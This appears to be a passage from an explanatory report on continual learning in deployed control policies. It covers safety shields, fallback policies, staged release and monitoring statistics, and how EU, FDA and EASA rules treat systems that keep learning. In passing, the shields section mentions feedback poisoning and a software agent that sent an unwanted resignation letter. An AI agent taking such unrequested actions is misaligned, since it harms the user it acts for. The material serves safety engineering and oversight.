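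Safer behavior also earned less reward. The arm learned to approach targets more slowly, or to stay away from a target close to the second joint's limit. Where the simulation-trained policy was already unsafe, the penalty slowed the correction, because it preserves unsafe behavior as well as safe behavior.

In a second test, the arm had to guide a gripper to a small box without hitting the stand. After 100 practice episodes with the box in one position, grasping success on the real arm rose from 20% to 60%, and the average cost fell to zero. In a realistic simulation, success rose from 20% to 40%. These results are encouraging but weak evidence, because they come from only five seeds. The team did not repeat the comparison of strategies on this task.

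The method assumes that real conditions stay within the simulated ranges, and it cannot detect when they don't. The practice was also far too short to reveal the slow loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues found.

### Shields and fallback policies

A limit on average cost still permits occasional accidents. If a collision has a cost of 100 and the average cost per episode must stay below 1, the policy may collide in almost one episode in 100. A shield instead checks each action just before the machine carries it out and replaces any that could lead to danger.

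Consider a warehouse robot that moves at speed $v$ on a floor with friction $\mu$. Its braking distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 metres per second with a friction of 0.3, this is 0.68 metres. A shield could brake whenever an obstacle comes within that distance plus a margin for delay. The calculation doesn't use the policy's weights, so engineers can test the shield once and keep it while the policy learns. It also limits the damage if someone poisons the policy's feedback.

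The shield is reliable only if its assumptions hold. If an oil spill lowers the friction to 0.1, the robot needs 2.04 metres to stop and will hit the obstacle. The shield also assumes that the sensors detect the obstacle, that the brakes work and that nobody steps into the gap. A designer could assume a friction of 0.1 everywhere, but the robot would then start braking three times as far from every shelf.

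Shields can also distort what the policy learns. Suppose the policy commands full speed toward a wall and the shield stops the robot. If the training data record the command and the harmless result, the policy does not learn to slow down near walls. The robot then depends on the shield and will hit the wall the first time the shield fails. A small penalty in the reward for each intervention discourages this, and a rising number of interventions is a sign to the operator that the policy is getting worse.

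For software agents, a shield can be a rule requiring a person to confirm every payment or outgoing email. Such a rule would have stopped the unwanted resignation letter in Mishra's example. But someone has to anticipate a type of harm before they can write a rule against it.

A learning policy also has to try actions whose results it doesn't know. Safe exploration methods restrict it to actions whose worst plausible result is acceptable. A robot might raise its speed by 5% at a time and stop when it begins to slip. This assumes that danger increases gradually, but a tyre can lose its grip suddenly.

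Han and Feng's policy accepts more risk as it learns about its surroundings. Their method predicts the whole range of possible future costs instead of only the average, so the policy can begin by planning for the worst few per cent of outcomes. These predictions come from simulation, so they omit any danger that the simulator leaves out.

A fallback policy takes over when the learning policy puts the machine at risk. Josifovski and colleagues describe a system by Cao and colleagues in which a learning "student" works alongside a "teacher" that uses a model of the machine to verify safety. The teacher depends on expert knowledge of that machine, and it must take over while recovery is still possible. This timing matters because a humanoid in mid-stride or a drone in flight can't just brake, as a wheeled robot usually can.

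Fallback policies also go out of date. A frozen fallback that worked when the robot was new may fail after a year of wear, and the operator may not notice because the fallback rarely runs. It needs regular tests even if its weights never change.

### Checks between learning and release

MathWorks' *Examine Approaches to Fine Tune a Deployed Policy* describes a setup in which one computer controls the machine and sends its experience to a second computer, which trains the policy and periodically sends back new weights. The main purpose is to keep slow training calculations from delaying the controls, but the separation also lets engineers test new weights before the machine uses them.

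MathWorks recommends checking the controller's code in stages, first in simulation and then on the controller's own processor. A further stage, hardware-in-the-loop testing, runs a model of the environment in real time on dedicated hardware. The worked example from MathWorks uses a policy that does not learn after deployment. If a policy keeps learning, checks of its behaviour are out of date as soon as its weights change, although checks of its computing time remain valid as long as the network keeps the same size.

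Engineers can keep the simulator up to date by refitting it to recordings from the field and adding each real failure as a test that every later version has to pass. If the policy also trains on those scenarios, engineers need to hold others out for testing, because a policy can learn to handle the scenarios it practised and still fail on new variants, as KataGo did with ring positions in Go. The recordings mostly cover situations that earlier versions got into, so they may miss problems that a new version creates.

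Staged release gives a new version to a small part of the fleet first. In a fleet of 10,000 robots that each complete 100 episodes a day, a trial group of 1% completes 3,000 episodes in about seven hours. A version that fails in 1% of episodes would cause about 30 failures in that group, compared with 3,000 if the whole fleet had switched. But if a new version arrives every two hours, the trial group completes only about 830 episodes per version. A version that fails in 1 episode in 1,000 would then have a 43% chance of passing without a failure. The operator must either slow the updates or use a larger trial group, which exposes more people to an untested version.

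This calculation also holds only if every robot in the trial group has the same weights. If each robot learns separately, the fleet has 10,000 different policies, and a good record for one is only indirect evidence about the others.

Switchback tests, like those at Lyft, can measure whether a learning system is still better than the old one. Behdin and colleagues describe them as a form of safety validation that can continue after release. The tests are less useful for detecting rare failures, because a month-long average can improve while an occasional accident becomes more likely. The policy also changes during the test, so the result reflects several weeks of learning rather than the version in use at the end.

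Monitoring has to distinguish a real decline from bad luck. Suppose a fleet normally fails in 0.1% of episodes, and an alarm goes off whenever a batch of 3,000 episodes contains ten or more failures. If the failure rate rises to 0.5%, the alarm has a 93% chance of going off after one batch. At the normal rate, the chance of a false alarm is only 0.11% per batch, but the fleet completes about 330 batches a day, so a false alarm would occur roughly every three days. If each one triggered an automatic rollback, the fleet would often lose useful learning for no reason.

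Behdin and colleagues recommend monitoring performance, changes in the data and safety limits, with fallback policies ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. If the new version has worn out a robot's joint or changed where drivers wait, rolling back to the old weights means running the previous version in conditions where nobody has tested it.

### Freeze, retrain or keep learning?

All these checks take time and money, which is the main argument for freezing a policy. Engineers can test a frozen policy at length, list its failures and estimate how often they occur. After an accident, investigators can rerun the same weights. They can do the same with a learning system if the operator saves every version, which is easy with 12 versions a day but harder when a network updates hundreds of times a second, as the small networks at Physical Intelligence did.

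Behdin and colleagues reply that frozen policies aren't a safer alternative, because when the world changes, a frozen policy either degrades or needs people to intervene. They also cite the large literature on safe reinforcement learning as a sign that adaptation is necessary for safety. That literature shows that many researchers want safe adaptation, but not that they have achieved it. On Josifovski's robot arm, two of the four continual learning methods drove the joints into their safety limits.

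Behdin and colleagues also concede that freezing policies after training has often worked. The Go program AlphaGo and controllers for stratospheric balloons and experimental fusion reactors were all trained extensively and then kept fixed. They think this worked because the environments were stable or easy to simulate, or because the deployments were short or confined. A defender of frozen policies could agree and add that many commercial uses meet at least one of these conditions.

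Retraining at intervals is a compromise in which people decide when to update the policy and fully test each version. Behdin and colleagues object that this ties the policy to human judgement about when and how to update. They give planetary exploration as a case where people may know too little to judge. Yet nobody can repair a robot on another planet after a bad update, so that example also supports caution.

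An operator who retrains a policy periodically instead of continually loses more reward the faster conditions change. If a policy loses reward at a steady rate of $d$ per week and retraining restores full performance every $T$ weeks, the average loss is $dT/2$. A policy that loses 1% a week and is retrained every four weeks therefore loses 2% on average. Continual learning could add at most that 2%, before subtracting the cost of supervising it. If the policy instead loses 1% an hour, it loses all its reward within five days, so monthly retraining is too slow.

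Behdin and colleagues recommend that operators use continual learning if the system still receives feedback, its performance declines without intervention, and retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. By this test, a robot that wears slowly doesn't need continual learning if it can be retrained cheaply and reliably.

Their case also depends on feedback the operator can trust. They acknowledge that a robot vacuum cleaner's success can be measured with many instruments in a factory but only occasionally in a home, and that a failing sensor can corrupt what a system learns. They still count click-through and acceptance rates as reliable, but GitHub's trouble with short, simple suggestions shows that acceptance rates can mislead.

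They also suggest that a continual learner could adapt to new safety rules without retraining from scratch. This seems a poor use of trial and error, because a system that learns a rule from penalties has to break it first. An operator who knows about a new rule can put it into a shield the day it takes effect.

The dispute is partly about what counts as learning. Behdin and colleagues allow that a network with fixed weights might qualify if it adapts through its memory of recent events, but they consider it an open question whether a limited memory is enough. An operator could therefore rely on the network's memory for fast changes and scheduled retraining for slow ones, and test every weight update.

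How often to update a policy also depends on how much harm a mistake can do and how quickly evidence accumulates. A new version of Tab reaches 3,000 requests in under a second, and a bad suggestion usually just distracts the user for a moment, so frequent updates make sense. A robot that works near people produces far less evidence, and each failure can injure someone, so the case for holding its weights fixed between full tests is much stronger.

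### How regulators treat systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against such feedback loops. Article 15 also requires all high-risk systems to remain accurate and robust throughout their lifetimes, which would cover a system that forgets how to handle ice.

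Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a provider normally needs a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes a system makes by learning automatically in use do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* also requires the provider to have described them in the technical documentation.

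No provider can list a neural network's future weights, so much depends on what "pre-determined" means. A provider could plausibly specify which parts of the network may change, by how much, and which tests each version must pass. Limits like Josifovski's would help, although an average cost limit and a penalty do not strictly bound what the policy will do.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 15. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The amendment did not change Article 15(4) or Article 43(4). Article 43 was not postponed, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk were, so the exception in Article 43(4) will have little practical effect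 before those dates.

Systems on the market before these dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether months of learning would count as such a change.

Many robots will come under different rules, because the same amendment moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must reflect the part of the Act that contains Article 15(4). The amendment doesn't list Article 43 among the provisions to carry over, so robot makers can't yet assume that the exception for planned learning will apply to them.

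In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer describe the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. The agency reviews this plan with the device. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without new applications, but other changes may still require one. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that such guidance is not legally binding.

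This kind of plan suits scheduled retraining because the manufacturer can apply the same tests to each new version. It is harder to write for a device that updates itself without pausing for testing, because the plan would have to justify the learning process.

Aviation regulators have moved more cautiously. NASA slides from 2021 describe the first AI guidelines from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as aimed at supervised, off-line learning, in which training ends before the system goes into use. EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI covers supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The public comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA had yet to respond to the comments. A second proposal will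 apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft concept paper that extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, where the human user may not be present. Its announcement doesn't mention learning during operation. Covering reinforcement learning does not imply permitting a policy to learn during operation, because the policy can be trained in a simulator and then fly with frozen weights. However, the EU's 2026 amendment requires future aviation rules on AI safety components to take into account the Act's high-risk requirements, which include Article 15(4) on systems that continue to learn.
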